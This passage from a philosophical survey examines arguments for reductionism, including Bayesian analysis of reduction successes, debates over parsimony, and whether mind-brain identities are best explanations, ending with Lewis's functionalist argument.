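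Cartwright's doubts concern physics itself. Physicists confirm their laws mostly in laboratories, where they shield a system from outside influences, or in naturally isolated systems such as the planets. She borrows Otto Neurath's example of a banknote swept by the wind across a square in Vienna. No physicist can predict where it will land. Cartwright argues that our evidence supports the laws of mechanics only where we can build a model that fits, so we are only assuming that they govern the banknote. Elsewhere there may be other laws, or none, which is why she compares the laws of nature to a patchwork.

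Reductionists usually reply that physicists fail with the banknote because the calculation is too hard. This is plausible, but if they explain every failure this way, failures can't count against reductionism, and successes then support it less. They need cases where a calculation was once too hard and later became manageable, such as the hydrogen molecule. In 1927, calculations left a third of the bond's strength unexplained, and someone who thought the laws of nature were a patchwork could have suggested that a further chemical law supplied it. James and Coolidge later recovered almost all of it from the same laws by calculating better.

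Cartwright can answer that a molecule with two electrons is an unusually tidy system, so explaining it provides little evidence about a brain or a market. It is also unknown how often attempts at reduction fail, because scientists seldom publish failed explanations. Oppenheim and Putnam defined direct support as, roughly, the proportion of confirming to disconfirming cases, but they listed only the confirming ones.

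The patchwork view faces a difficulty where the patches overlap. A living cell belongs to biology, but it is made of molecules, and biochemists can compare how those molecules behave in the cell with how they behave in a test tube. If different laws applied in living things, this comparison should reveal it. Biochemists have not found the difference that vitalists expected. Psychologists and social scientists have no comparison as direct, because nobody can take a belief out of a person and study it in isolation.

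## How much can an inference to the best explanation establish here?

Psychologists and social scientists can't test reductionism as directly as biochemists can, so a reductionist has to argue about minds and markets from successes in other domains. A domain is the subject matter of one branch of science, such as heat, heredity or the chemical bond. She might argue by simple induction that researchers have found reductive explanations in the domains they have studied, so they will find them in the rest. Or she might use an inference to the best explanation and argue that reductionism is probably true because it would explain better than its rivals why attempts at reductive explanation keep succeeding.

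The simple induction works only if success in one domain is a guide to success in another. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* illustrates the difficulty with an unknown physical process that produces either A or B on each trial. If we know nothing else about the process and want to start out impartial, we could treat every possible sequence of results as equally probable. After ten As in a row, the chance of another A is then still one half, as with a fair coin. Or we could follow Laplace and treat every possible proportion of As as equally probable. After n As and no Bs, the probability of another A is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten. Both starting points obey the rules of probability, and both look impartial. If each domain is a trial and each reduction an A, ten reductions are either strong evidence about the eleventh domain or no evidence at all, depending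 on which assumption we started with.

The abductive argument offers a reason to connect the domains, but the reductionist has to choose her hypothesis carefully. According to *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, a good explanation must be more basic than what it explains, as a cause is more basic than its effect. "Every domain has a reductive explanation" doesn't meet this condition. It guarantees the ten successes only because it includes them, just as the fact that all the apples in a crate are ripe guarantees that ten of them are, without explaining why. Ontological reductionism, the view that higher-level things are nothing over and above lower-level ones, is a better candidate because it would explain why people who look for lower-level explanations tend to find them.

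### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes's theorem gives a rule for comparing two hypotheses, H and K, in the light of evidence e:

odds of H against K after e = odds before e × Pr(e | H) / Pr(e | K).

Here Pr(e | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours H over K. All the numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

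Suppose researchers tried to reduce ten domains and succeeded every time. Assume that success is certain if reductionism is true. This is generous to reductionism, since Fodor thinks a domain can consist entirely of physical things and still have no reductive explanation. The rival piecemeal hypothesis gives each domain an independent 0.8 chance of being reducible, so the probability of ten successes is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The evidence therefore favours reductionism by about 9 to 1. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now be about 90 per cent confident of reductionism, and someone who began at 10 per cent should be at about 51 per cent.

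The ratio depends heavily on the figure of 0.8. With 0.5 it would be 1,024 to 1, and with 0.95 only 1.7 to 1. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that reductions are rare, and weak evidence against the view that they are common but not universal.

Ten successes in ten attempts is also unrealistic, because researchers may fail to find a reductive explanation that exists. Suppose they have so far found one in half of the domains that have one. Each success still favours reductionism by a ratio of 1.25. But the probability that a domain remains unexplained is 0.5 if reductionism is true and 0.6 if the piecemeal hypothesis is true, so each unexplained domain counts slightly against reductionism. Five unexplained domains alongside the ten successes would reduce the overall ratio from about 9 to about 3.7.

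Selection can weaken the inference more. If scientists publish only their successes, we know only that they succeeded at least ten times in some unknown number of attempts, which is much less surprising than ten successes in ten attempts. Scientists also tend to begin with problems they expect to solve, so even a believer in the piecemeal hypothesis might have given each of the first ten domains a 0.98 chance of success. The table shows the effect of selection, assuming throughout that the evidence is certain if reductionism is true.

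| What happened | Probability if the rival is true | Ratio in favour of reductionism |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers tried ten domains and reduced all ten | 0.107 | 9.3 |
| They tried twelve and published ten or more successes | 0.558 | 1.8 |
| They tried twenty and published ten or more successes | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| They tried ten easy domains and reduced all ten | 0.817 | 1.2 |
| They reduced ten domains, and the rival exempts only consciousness | 1 | 1 |

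The ratio in the last row doesn't depend on selection. On the one-exception hypothesis, everything except consciousness is reducible. Ten successes outside consciousness are as probable on this hypothesis as on reductionism, so the ratio is 1, and a thousand more such successes wouldn't change it.

The successes can still raise confidence in reductionism. Suppose someone gives reductionism a probability of 20 per cent, the one-exception hypothesis 20 per cent and the piecemeal hypothesis 60 per cent. After ten successes without any selection, she should give them about 43, 43 and 14 per cent. Her confidence in reductionism has more than doubled, but she has no more reason than before to prefer it to the one-exception hypothesis.

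### Is simplicity evidence in philosophy?

A reductionist may reply that an exception makes a theory more complicated, and that we should prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. In Bayesian terms, reductionism would then have a higher prior probability. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) asks why scientists are right to prefer simpler theories, and whether their reasons also favour physicalism over dualism.

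Huemer thinks the most promising reason to favour simpler theories involves likelihoods. If your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment, a power cut would explain this, and so would a burnt-out bulb together with a computer crash. The power cut is simpler, and it is also better supported, because it could only have produced a simultaneous failure, while the bulb and the computer could have failed hours apart. If you instead come home after six months away and find both of them off, a power cut is still the simpler explanation. But it would have to be in progress when you arrived, while the bulb and the computer could have failed at any time in those six months, so two separate failures are more probable. Huemer concludes that simplicity matters only when the simpler theory fits a narrower range of possible observations.

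Huemer thinks physicalism doesn't fit a narrower range of possible findings than dualism. A dualist can adjust the laws that connect mental and physical events to suit whatever neuroscientists find, and a physicalist can adjust her claims about which physical states underlie which mental ones. Huemer finds the other reasons for preferring simpler theories no more helpful here. One is that there is no limit to how complicated a theory can be, so if the probabilities are to add up to 1, they must eventually shrink as complexity grows. This applies to a series of theories with one, two or three unseen planets, but physicalism and dualism aren't steps in such a series. Another is that complicated theories outnumber simple ones, so each gets a smaller share of the probability. But there are at least three theories on which reality is of one basic kind (physicalism, idealism and neutral monism),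 and only one, dualism, on which mind and matter are two basic kinds. Nor can philosophers appeal to a record of success like that of science.

McIntyre also doubts that the scientific case for simplicity applies to philosophy. Complex scientific models tend to fit random noise in the data, which is a good reason to prefer simpler ones, but philosophers' data are not noisy in this way. Elliott Sober, whose *Ockham's Razors* (2015) reaches conclusions similar to Huemer's, sees no basis for saying how probable the observed association between pain and brain activity would be if pain were not brain activity. The same objection applies to the figure of 0.8 in the calculation above.

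In *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, Bradley (2017) replies that Huemer's favoured reason does apply to physicalism. Physicalism implies causal closure, while dualism allows closure to fail, so dualism fits a wider range of observations. Evidence for closure should therefore favour physicalism. Huemer objects that scientists have not yet explained everything that happens in the brain. Bradley answers that this affects how much evidence we have, not whether simplicity is relevant.

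Bradley has the stronger argument here, but he also points out that some dualists accept closure. Epiphenomenalists, for example, believe that physical events cause experiences and that experiences cause nothing physical. If we had already ruled out every dualist theory on which closure fails, closure would be certain on the remaining theories too, and evidence for it would favour neither side, as in the last row of the table.

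Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, uses the history of science to defend simplicity as such a virtue. Scientists have often found a single explanation for similar phenomena in different systems. Before 1905, physicists attributed the current in a conductor near a magnet to electric forces if the magnet was moving and to magnetic forces if the conductor was moving. Einstein proposed one explanation for both cases. Each discovery of this kind is some evidence that other striking similarities have a common explanation.

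Lange applies this defence to theories about human practices, such as giving explanations, and only suggests that it may extend to theories about what exists. Even if it does extend that far, it would give reductionism limited help, because Lange thinks that unity is rarer among more diverse phenomena, and reductionists claim unity across everything the sciences study. The defence also relies on a list of past successes, so the same selection effects apply to it.

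A reductionist can still object to an exception that someone adds only to escape refutation. Lange discusses Sober's example of two students who hand in identical papers. If they worked independently, the match is an extraordinary coincidence. We could make the match certain by adding to the hypothesis that they happened to write the same words, but this expanded hypothesis would have been very improbable from the start. Dualists did not add their exception to escape refutation. Broad exempted the qualities of experience in 1925, before Heitler and London had explained the chemical bond, and his reasons did not depend on the record of reductions. Those reasons may be bad, but successful reductions in other domains can't show that they are.

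### Bad lots and only explanations

The calculation compared reductionism only with rivals that somebody has already thought of. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the best explanation on such a list may only be the best of a bad lot, because the true explanation may be missing. Adding "or something else" to the list doesn't help. Reductionism and its denial cover every possibility, but the denial includes the one-exception hypothesis, every version of the piecemeal hypothesis and theories nobody has formulated, so nobody can say how probable ten successes would be if reductionism were false.

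Defenders of the inference usually reply that we should accept the best explanation only if it is good enough. Schupbach calls this reply ad hoc in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*. Woodward (2024) gives a more useful answer from scientific practice in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*. Researchers can sometimes map the possible theories and exclude them in groups. Physicists who test general relativity, for instance, describe its possible rivals with a small set of measurable quantities and principles. When an experiment confirms one of the principles, they can reject every theory that violates it, including theories nobody has written down.

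Woodward contrasts inference to the best explanation with inference to the only explanation, in which researchers gather evidence until one candidate remains. He thinks many famous examples of inference to the best explanation are really inferences to the only explanation. When the physicist J. J. Thomson argued that cathode rays were charged particles, he wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion". On Woodward's reading, Thomson meant that no other explanation was consistent with his evidence.

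For Woodward, the fact that a hypothesis would explain something well is usually a reason to investigate it, not a reason to believe it. Suppose a trial shows that a drug works. A detailed hypothesis about how it works would explain more, but the trial is no evidence for the details. Sober and William Roche state a similar view as an equation. Let O be an observation, and let X be the fact that hypothesis H, if true, would explain O. They claim that

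Pr(H | O and X) = Pr(H | O),

so that once we have O, learning X gives H no further support.

This does not affect the Bayesian calculation, which used only the probabilities of the evidence, but it matters where those probabilities are equal. Biochemists had direct evidence against vital forces, so they did not need to judge whether vitalism was the better explanation of life. An epiphenomenalist, however, can accept every observation that a physicalist accepts. Woodward notes that competing metaphysical theories rarely differ in their testable consequences, and concludes that his argument undermines the use of inference to the best explanation in metaphysics.

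He does allow one exception, which is that a theory may be less well supported if it fits the evidence only when its adjustable quantities take very particular values. Ptolemy had to choose his values specially to reproduce a certain regularity in the motions of the outer planets, whereas that regularity follows from a few central assumptions of Copernicus's system. A reductionist might try to show that dualism needs similar adjustment, but this will not favour her view if Huemer is right that physicalists have just as many assumptions to adjust.

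### Accepting several explanations, or withholding judgement

People who use inference to the best explanation normally expect it to pick out one hypothesis. Schupbach argues that the best explanation may instead be a combination of hypotheses. If a doctor cannot tell which of several causes produced a patient's Parkinson's disease, she should conclude only that one or another of them did. If the evidence points to a gene and a pesticide acting together, she should accept both. To decide how much to conclude, Schupbach measures how well h explains e by

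E(e, h) = log [ Pr(e | h) × √Pr(h) / Pr(e) ].

A more detailed hypothesis may make the evidence more probable, which raises the score, but it is less probable itself, which lowers the score.

Schupbach tests the measure on three coins. One is fair, one lands heads three quarters of the time, and one lands heads a quarter of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and throws heads, tails, tails, heads. The fair coin is the best single explanation, but its probability is only about 0.47 and its score is −0.089. The claim that it was one of the three coins scores higher, at 0, so the best conclusion is to withhold judgement. After four more throws bring the total to four heads and four tails, the fair coin scores 0.025 and becomes the best explanation.

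We can apply the same measure to the three hypotheses about reduction, with the earlier starting probabilities of 20, 20 and 60 per cent. As an explanation of ten successes, reductionism scores −0.016. The claim that either everything reduces or everything except consciousness does scores 0.134, more than any other combination. The scores depend on invented numbers, but the order of these two does not, because both claims make the successes certain and the either-or claim is more probable to begin with. Replacing the square root with any other positive power would not change the order either. So by Schupbach's measure, the best explanation of successes outside consciousness does not settle whether consciousness reduces.

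The measure can also favour accepting two explanations together. Reductionism is compatible with the suggestion that scientists begin with easy problems, and together they explain why chemists have many reductive explanations and economists have few, which reductionism alone does not. But someone who accepts the piecemeal hypothesis can add the same suggestion to her view, and the record then gives little reason to prefer reductionism, as the row for easy domains in the table shows.

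### What would lower confidence in reductionism?

An unexplained domain lowers confidence in reductionism a little, as in the calculation with five such domains. A gap between calculated and measured values would lower it more if the gap remained as methods improved, unlike the one for the strength of the bond in the hydrogen molecule. If careful calculations for some living system converged on a value that differed from the measured one, and physicists could find no error, a separate law for that system would become a serious possibility.

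Huemer imagines a similar discovery in the brain, in which neuroscientists find events that standard physical and chemical causes cannot account for but non-physical mental causes could. Physicalists could respond by proposing an unidentified physical cause, since they don't restrict the physical to what physicists recognise today. Huemer grants that the discovery might still make physicalism less plausible. But if physicalists would call any cause of a brain event physical, closure would hold whatever neuroscientists found, so evidence for closure could not support physicalism over dualism.

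Some discoveries would count only against claims narrower than ontological reductionism. If researchers searched thoroughly for a type of brain state common to all pains and found none, they would have evidence against type identity, but ontological reductionists could appeal to multiple realisation. Two people in exactly the same physical state, only one of them in pain, would be a far more serious problem for reductionists. But Huemer points out that nobody could verify that the two states were exactly the same, so a physicalist could always suspect a hidden difference.

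Explanatory reductionism is easier to test. Researchers in psychology or economics could list in advance the reductive explanations they plan to attempt, then report the failures along with the successes. If most attempts failed even with good data and enough computing power, confidence in explanatory reductionism should fall, although people and markets might still be made up entirely of physical things.

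## Do mind-brain identities earn belief by explaining correlations?

Successful reductions in other domains can't show whether consciousness is an exception, so some philosophers argue from evidence about consciousness itself. Particular kinds of experience seem to correlate with particular kinds of brain activity. Identity theorists believe that each kind of experience is a kind of brain activity, and many think we should accept this because it explains the correlations better than any rival view.

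### Smart's appeal to parsimony

Smart defended the identity theory in 1959, in a paper excerpted in MIT's *Sensations and brain processes* (2015). He claimed that when someone reports a pain or an afterimage, the event she reports is a process in her brain, but not that "pain" means the same as some description of the brain. People who know nothing about electricity can talk about lightning, although lightning is an electrical discharge. Similarly, Aristotle could report his sensations accurately while believing that the brain was an organ for cooling the body.

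Smart's main reason for identifying sensations with brain processes was Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. Scientists were explaining more and more about organisms by physics and chemistry, a point for which he cited Oppenheim and Putnam in a footnote to *Sensations and Brain Processes*. If sensations only accompanied brain processes, physics would explain everything except sensations, which Smart found "frankly unbelievable". He called such sensations "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from Herbert Feigl, because special laws outside physics would have to connect them to the physical world.

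Smart also objected to the form of these laws. He expected physicists to discover new ultimate laws, but only about simple things such as particles. A law connecting brain processes with pain would have to mention an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. Smart's expectation is an induction from the laws physicists have found so far, which they found by studying simple systems. His description would not have surprised Broad, who expected the laws about experience to be of a different kind.

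Observation can show that sensations are processes in the brain and not in the heart or liver, but Smart thought no conceivable experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism. He compared epiphenomenalism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that the Earth came into existence about 4000 BC with fossils already in its rocks. Gosse's theory fits every observation but does not explain the shape of any fossil bone.

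The comparison overstates how much the identity theory explains. Palaeontologists can explain the shape of a pterodactyl's bones by describing how pterodactyls evolved from earlier animals. An identity theorist who says that pain is a certain brain process posits one fewer law than the dualist, but she has not explained why that process is a pain rather than an itch.

### The argument from correlations

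Later identity theorists tried to give their view a more scientific basis. Christopher Hill did so in 1991, Brian McLaughlin, who also wrote the history of British emergentism, in 2001 and 2010, and Jared Bates in 2009. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, adapts the argument from Bates roughly as follows:

1. For every type of conscious state, there is a type of physical state such that a creature is in the one if and only if it is in the other.
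2. Type identity would explain this, because the conscious state and the physical state would be the same state.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. Therefore, type identity is true.

The correlation in the first premise is much stronger than a statistical correlation, such as the one between height and weight. It has no exceptions, and it holds even in cases that never happen. For example, if you had been in the physical state a minute ago, you would have been in pain.

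Nobody has established a correlation this strong for every type of experience. If pain is multiply realised, for example because octopuses feel it without having the brain state we have, the first premise is false. Kim, whom Endicott quotes in *Species-Specific Properties*, suggested a narrower version. If human pain correlates with one brain state and canine pain with another, we may identify each with its own brain state. This version avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that pain in general is one physical property.

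Some identity theorists reply that the mismatch arises because we describe brains in fine detail but experiences only roughly. They expect that if we described experiences in equal detail, we would find that different species feel pain differently. This may be true, but nobody can yet compare a dog's pain with a person's closely enough to check.

Brandon Towl sees a dilemma for identity theorists who rely on neuroscience. Activity in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, is correlated with feelings of thirst, but relations other than identity can explain the correlation. The activity might cause thirst, for example. Loose correlations like this one do not point to identity, but if identity theorists insist on perfect correlations, they have too few cases to generalise to all experiences.

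The evidence also depends heavily on what people say about their experiences. In *Mind-brain identity and evidential insulation*, Hohwy (2011) illustrates the risk of relying on these reports with an invented particle that physicists can detect only by its vapour trail. If trails sometimes form without a particle, physicists may think they have correlated the particle with something else when they have correlated only the trail. They can't use the trails to find out how often this happens. Hohwy thinks philosophers exaggerate this problem for consciousness, but the correlations would be easier to trust if researchers had several independent ways to detect an experience.

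### Can an identity explain a correlation?

Kim argued in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) that even if researchers find the perfect correlations, identities could not explain them. One of his objections is that only two different things can be correlated. Smart had made the same point when he wrote that we correlate footprints with burglars, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes the burglar. If pain is a brain state, there is no correlation between them for the identity to explain.

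Kim's main objection is that identities only let us restate explanations we already have. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig (2013), in *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, give the example of Jean Giraud, the French comics artist who also drew under the name Moebius. Suppose biologists have explained why Giraud is 1.75 metres tall. If we learn that Giraud is Moebius, we can explain Moebius's height too. But the explanation still rests entirely on his genes and development, and the identity only lets us use the other name.

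Bates replied that an identity can explain a correlation without any help. Let Q be a type of conscious state and N a type of neural state, and suppose that Q = N. Any creature in Q is then in N, because Q is N, and for the same reason any creature in N is in Q. It follows that

for every creature x, x is in Q if and only if x is in N.

The identity is the only premise, so it does not seem to be passing on an explanation from somewhere else.

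Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig answer with a second derivation. It starts from the statement that every creature is in N if and only if it is in N, which is true by logic alone, and uses the identity to replace the first "N" with "Q". The conclusion is the same as Bates's, but this derivation uses the identity only to redescribe a trivial truth.

Whether this defeats Bates depends on what an explanation explains. Ned Block, whose reply to Kim appears in Morris's *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (2011), thinks that explanations depend on how we describe a fact. Someone can know that water froze without knowing that its molecules formed a lattice, even if these are the same event. Similarly, they can explain the lattice without being able to explain the freezing, and the identity then gives them the explanation they lacked.

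Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig think this leads to a further dilemma. Identity theorists usually say that identities need no explanation, because nobody can explain why a thing is itself. But if Q is N, the correlation is just as trivial, so it needs no explanation either and can't serve as the argument's evidence for the identity. If the correlation needs an explanation because we describe the state in two ways, then so does the identity. Most identity theorists who use this argument admit they can't explain the identity, which leaves them with unexplained facts, like the dualist's laws.

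Hohwy offers a way to avoid the first half of the dilemma. He says we need to explain the evidence of a correlation, which we have before we know whether there are two things or one. For example, an office manager might notice from phone records that two extensions are always engaged at the same times. Perhaps two colleagues always call each other, or a fault ties the lines together, or the directory lists one extension under two numbers. If the directory lists one extension twice, there was never a correlation between two lines, but the double listing still explains the manager's records.

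This seems to be a good reply to Kim, and it shows that an identity can explain something. But it doesn't show that the identity theorist explains the evidence better than the dualist does, so she still has to defend her third premise.

### Is identity the best explanation?

Hohwy tries to eliminate the rivals to mind-brain identity one at a time, using the identity of water and H₂O as his model. If water and H₂O were cause and effect, we would expect one to come before the other. If they were two effects of a common cause, we could change one without changing the other, but chemists who interfere with the bonds between H₂O molecules always find a change in the water. Irreducible laws connecting the two would fit poorly with the rest of science. He rejects the corresponding accounts of mind and brain for similar reasons.

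These tests work less well for experience. A dualist can say that her laws connect a brain state with a simultaneous experience, so the lack of a delay does not count against her. Anaesthetists can change a patient's experience by changing the patient's brain, but epiphenomenalists expect this too. The remaining objection is that such laws fit badly with physics, which is Smart's argument again.

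There are also more rivals than this list suggests. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, David Chalmers divides the most important views of consciousness into six classes, three of which treat consciousness as irreducible. Type identity also competes with other reductive views, such as those that allow for multiple realisation.

Hill and McLaughlin say that type identity is simpler than dualism in two ways. It adds no basic laws to those of physics, and it recognises only physical properties, some of which also have mental names. Melnyk, in his review of *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, uses the first point to avoid Kim's objection. He suggests that identity theorists could give up inference to the best explanation and adopt Philip Kitcher's account of evidence. On that account, we should prefer the hypothesis that fits the data with the fewest basic entities and laws, and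 it doesn't matter whether identities explain anything.

Identity theory posits less than dualism, but it may leave just as much unexplained. Suppose there are a hundred types of experience and the dualist needs a separate law for each. The identity theorist then needs a hundred identities. These are not laws of nature, so she is right that her world contains less. But if she can't derive any of them from physics, she has to accept as many unexplained statements as the dualist does. Chalmers and Frank Jackson make this objection in a passage that Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig quote. It is also far from clear, as Huemer's objections suggest, that positing less is evidence that a theory is true.

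### How scientists identify things

Kim also argued that scientists explain a correlation by finding a common cause or a single underlying process, not by claiming that the correlated things are identical. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Metals that conduct electricity well also tend to conduct heat well, because the same moving electrons carry both.

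McLaughlin replied with the case of light. When the physicist James Clerk Maxwell found that electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light, he proposed that light waves are electromagnetic waves. McLaughlin says the identity explains why the two occur in the same places at the same times, why they have the same speed and why materials bend them to the same degree.

Eronen agrees that identifying light with electromagnetic waves is a genuine identification, and that Kim was wrong to deny identities any role in science. But he points out that Maxwell argued from the similarity of their speeds. In 1865 Maxwell wrote that the speed he had calculated for magnetic disturbances was "so nearly that of light" that light itself was probably an electromagnetic wave. He did not argue from an observed correlation between light and electromagnetic waves, and could hardly have done so, because nobody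 had yet produced electromagnetic waves by electrical means and detected them. Heinrich Hertz did this in the 1880s and found that they reflect, refract and interfere as light does.

Eronen's second case comes from research on the eye. In 1969, Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from cats' retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. Fewer than 1 per cent of the cells behaved oddly. They responded sluggishly, and their response simply rose as the light grew brighter. Barlow and Levick called them "luminance units".

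Much later, other researchers found ganglion cells that contain a light-sensitive pigment called melanopsin. These cells respond to light even when signals from the rods and cones, the ordinary receptors, are blocked. They make up about 1 to 3 per cent of ganglion cells. They respond slowly, and their response too rises steadily with brightness. Eronen thought it extremely likely that they were the luminance units, but researchers had not yet measured the responses precisely enough to confirm this.

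The same thing happened with the faint "dark light" that people's eyes register in complete darkness. Experimenters measured its level in the 1940s and 1950s by testing what people could see. Others later measured the random noise that pigment molecules produce in the rods, and the two levels matched. The match made it very plausible that the dark light is this noise.

In each case, researchers had found two things by different methods and noticed that the two shared a measurable property. The identity explains why they share it. It can also be tested, because if A is B, every property of A must be a property of B. For example, the hypothesis that luminance units are melanopsin cells would be wrong if someone recorded from a luminance unit with an electrode and then found that the cell contained no melanopsin.

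Eronen argues that identity theorists propose the general mind-brain thesis only to explain why conscious and physical states occur together, not to explain a property they share. He also argues that the thesis makes no prediction that could distinguish it from dualism. McLaughlin himself defends it on the grounds that it makes our whole theory of the world simpler and more coherent.

Eronen adds that two properties can always occur together and still be distinct. Every animal with a heart has a circulatory system and vice versa, but having a heart is not the same as having a circulatory system. He says the same is true of being three-dimensional and having a volume, and of being a fermion, such as an electron, and having half-integer spin, a quantum property.

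Eronen's examples show that a perfect correlation is not enough to establish an identity, but identity theorists need not claim that it is. They claim that identity is the best explanation when the alternatives are poor, and in these cases we have better explanations than identity. An animal with a heart needs vessels to carry the blood that the heart pumps. Physicists can derive the connection between spin and the behaviour of fermions from relativity and quantum mechanics. Nobody has an explanation of this kind for the correlation between pain and brain states.

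His point about testing is more damaging. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig mention research that connects the intensity of a pain with one area of the cortex and its unpleasantness with another. Suppose a drug reduced activity in the first area, and patients reported that the pain was less intense but just as unpleasant. This would support the hypothesis that the intensity depends on that area and the unpleasantness does not. But, as Huemer pointed out, a dualist can adjust her laws to fit such results, so tests like this can show which brain state goes with a pain but not whether the pain is that brain state.

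### Identity as a tool for research

If mind-brain identities get their support from tests, philosophers may have been wrong to treat them as conclusions. William Bechtel and Robert McCauley argue for this in their heuristic identity theory, which develops earlier remarks by William Wimsatt. In their view, scientists propose an identity early, on limited evidence, and use it to guide research, rather than waiting until they have enough correlations to infer it. If a psychological process and a brain process are the same, whatever psychologists learn about the first should also be true of the second. Where the psychological and neuroscientific descriptions disagree, researchers know that at least one needs correcting.

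In *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)* (1999), Bechtel and McCauley present this as an answer to the objection from multiple realisation. They say in *Explanatory Pluralism* (2001) that the best reason to accept an identity between a mental and a brain process is that it promotes progress in explanation and prediction. Bechtel adds in *Mechanism, Dynamics, and Visual Experience* that a fruitful identity becomes part of a science's foundations and needs no separate justification.

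In *HIT and brain reward function*, Wright, Colombo and Beard (2017) tested this account against the history of research on pleasure. In the early 1950s, Robert Heath's team at Tulane University stimulated the brains of patients with schizophrenia. Four patients stimulated in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, described feeling jovial or euphoric. In 1953, James Olds was implanting an electrode in a rat at McGill University when he missed his target and placed it near the same area. The rat behaved as though the current were a reward. In later experiments with Peter Milner, one rat pressed a bar 7,500 times in twelve hours to get more stimulation.

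This led to hundreds of further studies. If Bechtel and McCauley are right, scientists should have started by proposing that pleasure is activity in a certain part of the brain. Wright and colleagues searched the early papers and found no such proposal. The scientists claimed that stimulation was correlated with reward, that the brain had particular places for pleasure, and that certain areas had the function of producing rewarding effects. Even Olds's phrase "pleasure center" refers to the source of pleasure and doesn't identify pleasure with brain activity.

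Wright and colleagues conclude that heuristic identity theory is not really a theory about identity. Scientists often guess where in the brain a function takes place and revise the guess later, but locating a process in the brain is different from identifying it with brain activity. Wright and colleagues also note that the theory's supporters had relied on only three or four case studies. A single additional case like theirs can't refute a claim about what scientists commonly do, but it shows that research can flourish without an identity claim.

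Fruitfulness is also weak evidence that an identity is true. Bechtel and McCauley expect the first identity researchers propose to be inaccurate, since part of its use is to help them find where it is wrong. A false hypothesis can therefore be very fruitful. By Woodward's standard, fruitfulness is a reason to investigate an identity but not to believe it.

Eronen accepts that his main argument does not affect their theory, because they do not start from correlations that need explaining. But he asks what new research would follow from identifying the felt quality of pain with a brain state. Scientists can study how pain affects attention, or which signals make it worse, without deciding whether the feeling is the brain state or only accompanies it.

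### Which identities can the argument support?

The explanatory argument works well for things that scientists can detect in more than one way, such as light, luminance units and dark light. A similar argument might show that long-term potentiation, a change in the connections between neurons, is how the brain stores memories, although this is controversial. Researchers can measure how long memories last and what disrupts them, then check whether the neural change lasts as long and is disrupted by the same things. We can describe memory storage without mentioning how anything feels, so a close enough match would leave little for a dualist to add.

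Identities can also gain support by letting us use explanations from one science in another. Block's example, as Morris reports it, is the freezing of water. Physicists can explain why H₂O molecules form a lattice when their mean kinetic energy falls. If water is H₂O, temperature is mean kinetic energy and freezing is the formation of a lattice, they have also explained why water freezes when it gets colder. Without the identities, they would need another account of why the molecules' behaviour is relevant to water. Kim is right that the physics provides most of the explanation, but we use the identities to apply it to water.

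Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig think that causal facts of this kind are also the best evidence for mind-brain identities. Suppose the experience of hearing a sudden bang causes fear, and neuroscientists explain how activity in the auditory cortex causes the brain activity that goes with fear. If the experience and the fear are these brain processes, the neuroscientists have explained why hearing the bang causes fear. An epiphenomenalist can't accept this explanation, because she denies that the experience causes anything. This gives the identity theorist an advantage over the epiphenomenalist that correlations alone did not.

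But to use this evidence, she must assume that experiences have effects, and she needs the causal closure of physics to rule out a dualist who assumes the same. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig add that she would be giving up part of her own position. Many identity theorists turned to inference to the best explanation because they thought that our concept of pain includes nothing about its causes and effects. If we already know what pain typically does, we can use functional reduction to identify it with a brain state. David Lewis thought we should arrive at mind-brain identities this way, which requires no inference from correlations.

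## Can reductive explanations be derived a priori from physics?

Smart identified pain with a brain process because he thought this was the simplest view of the facts. David Lewis thought the case for the identity depended little on simplicity. He argued in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) and *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) that the identity follows logically once we know what pain does and which brain state does it.

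### Lewis's detective story

Lewis imagines a detective who tells a household that three people, X, Y and Z, together planned the death of Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The listeners know X, Y and Z only through this story. They then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did exactly these things. Since "X" means whoever played a certain part in the story, and Plum played it, the listeners can deduce that Plum is X. They don't have to decide whether this is simpler than supposing that Plum merely accompanies X.

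Lewis thought that scientists often introduce theoretical terms in the same way, as names for whatever plays a certain causal role. He proposed to treat everyday mental words as if they also came from a theory, one made up of platitudes that everyone knows. Injuries usually cause pain, for example, and people in pain try to make it stop. Together the platitudes specify a causal role, R, and the argument for an identity is short:

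1. Pain is the state that plays role R.
2. Neural state N is the state that plays role R.
3. Therefore, pain is neural state N.

The first premise is a claim about meaning, so it is a priori if it is true. Physiologists have to establish the second by experiment. In 1966, Lewis expected them to find a physical state because he believed physics could in principle explain every physical event. That belief is a version of causal closure, so his argument needs the same physiological evidence as Papineau's. But unlike the explanatory argument for type identity, his does not require showing that identity explains the correlations better than its rivals.

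Dualists usually avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. They can say that a state might have all the usual causes and effects of pain without hurting. Lewis disagreed, because he thought every experience is defined by its causal role.

### Kim's functional reduction

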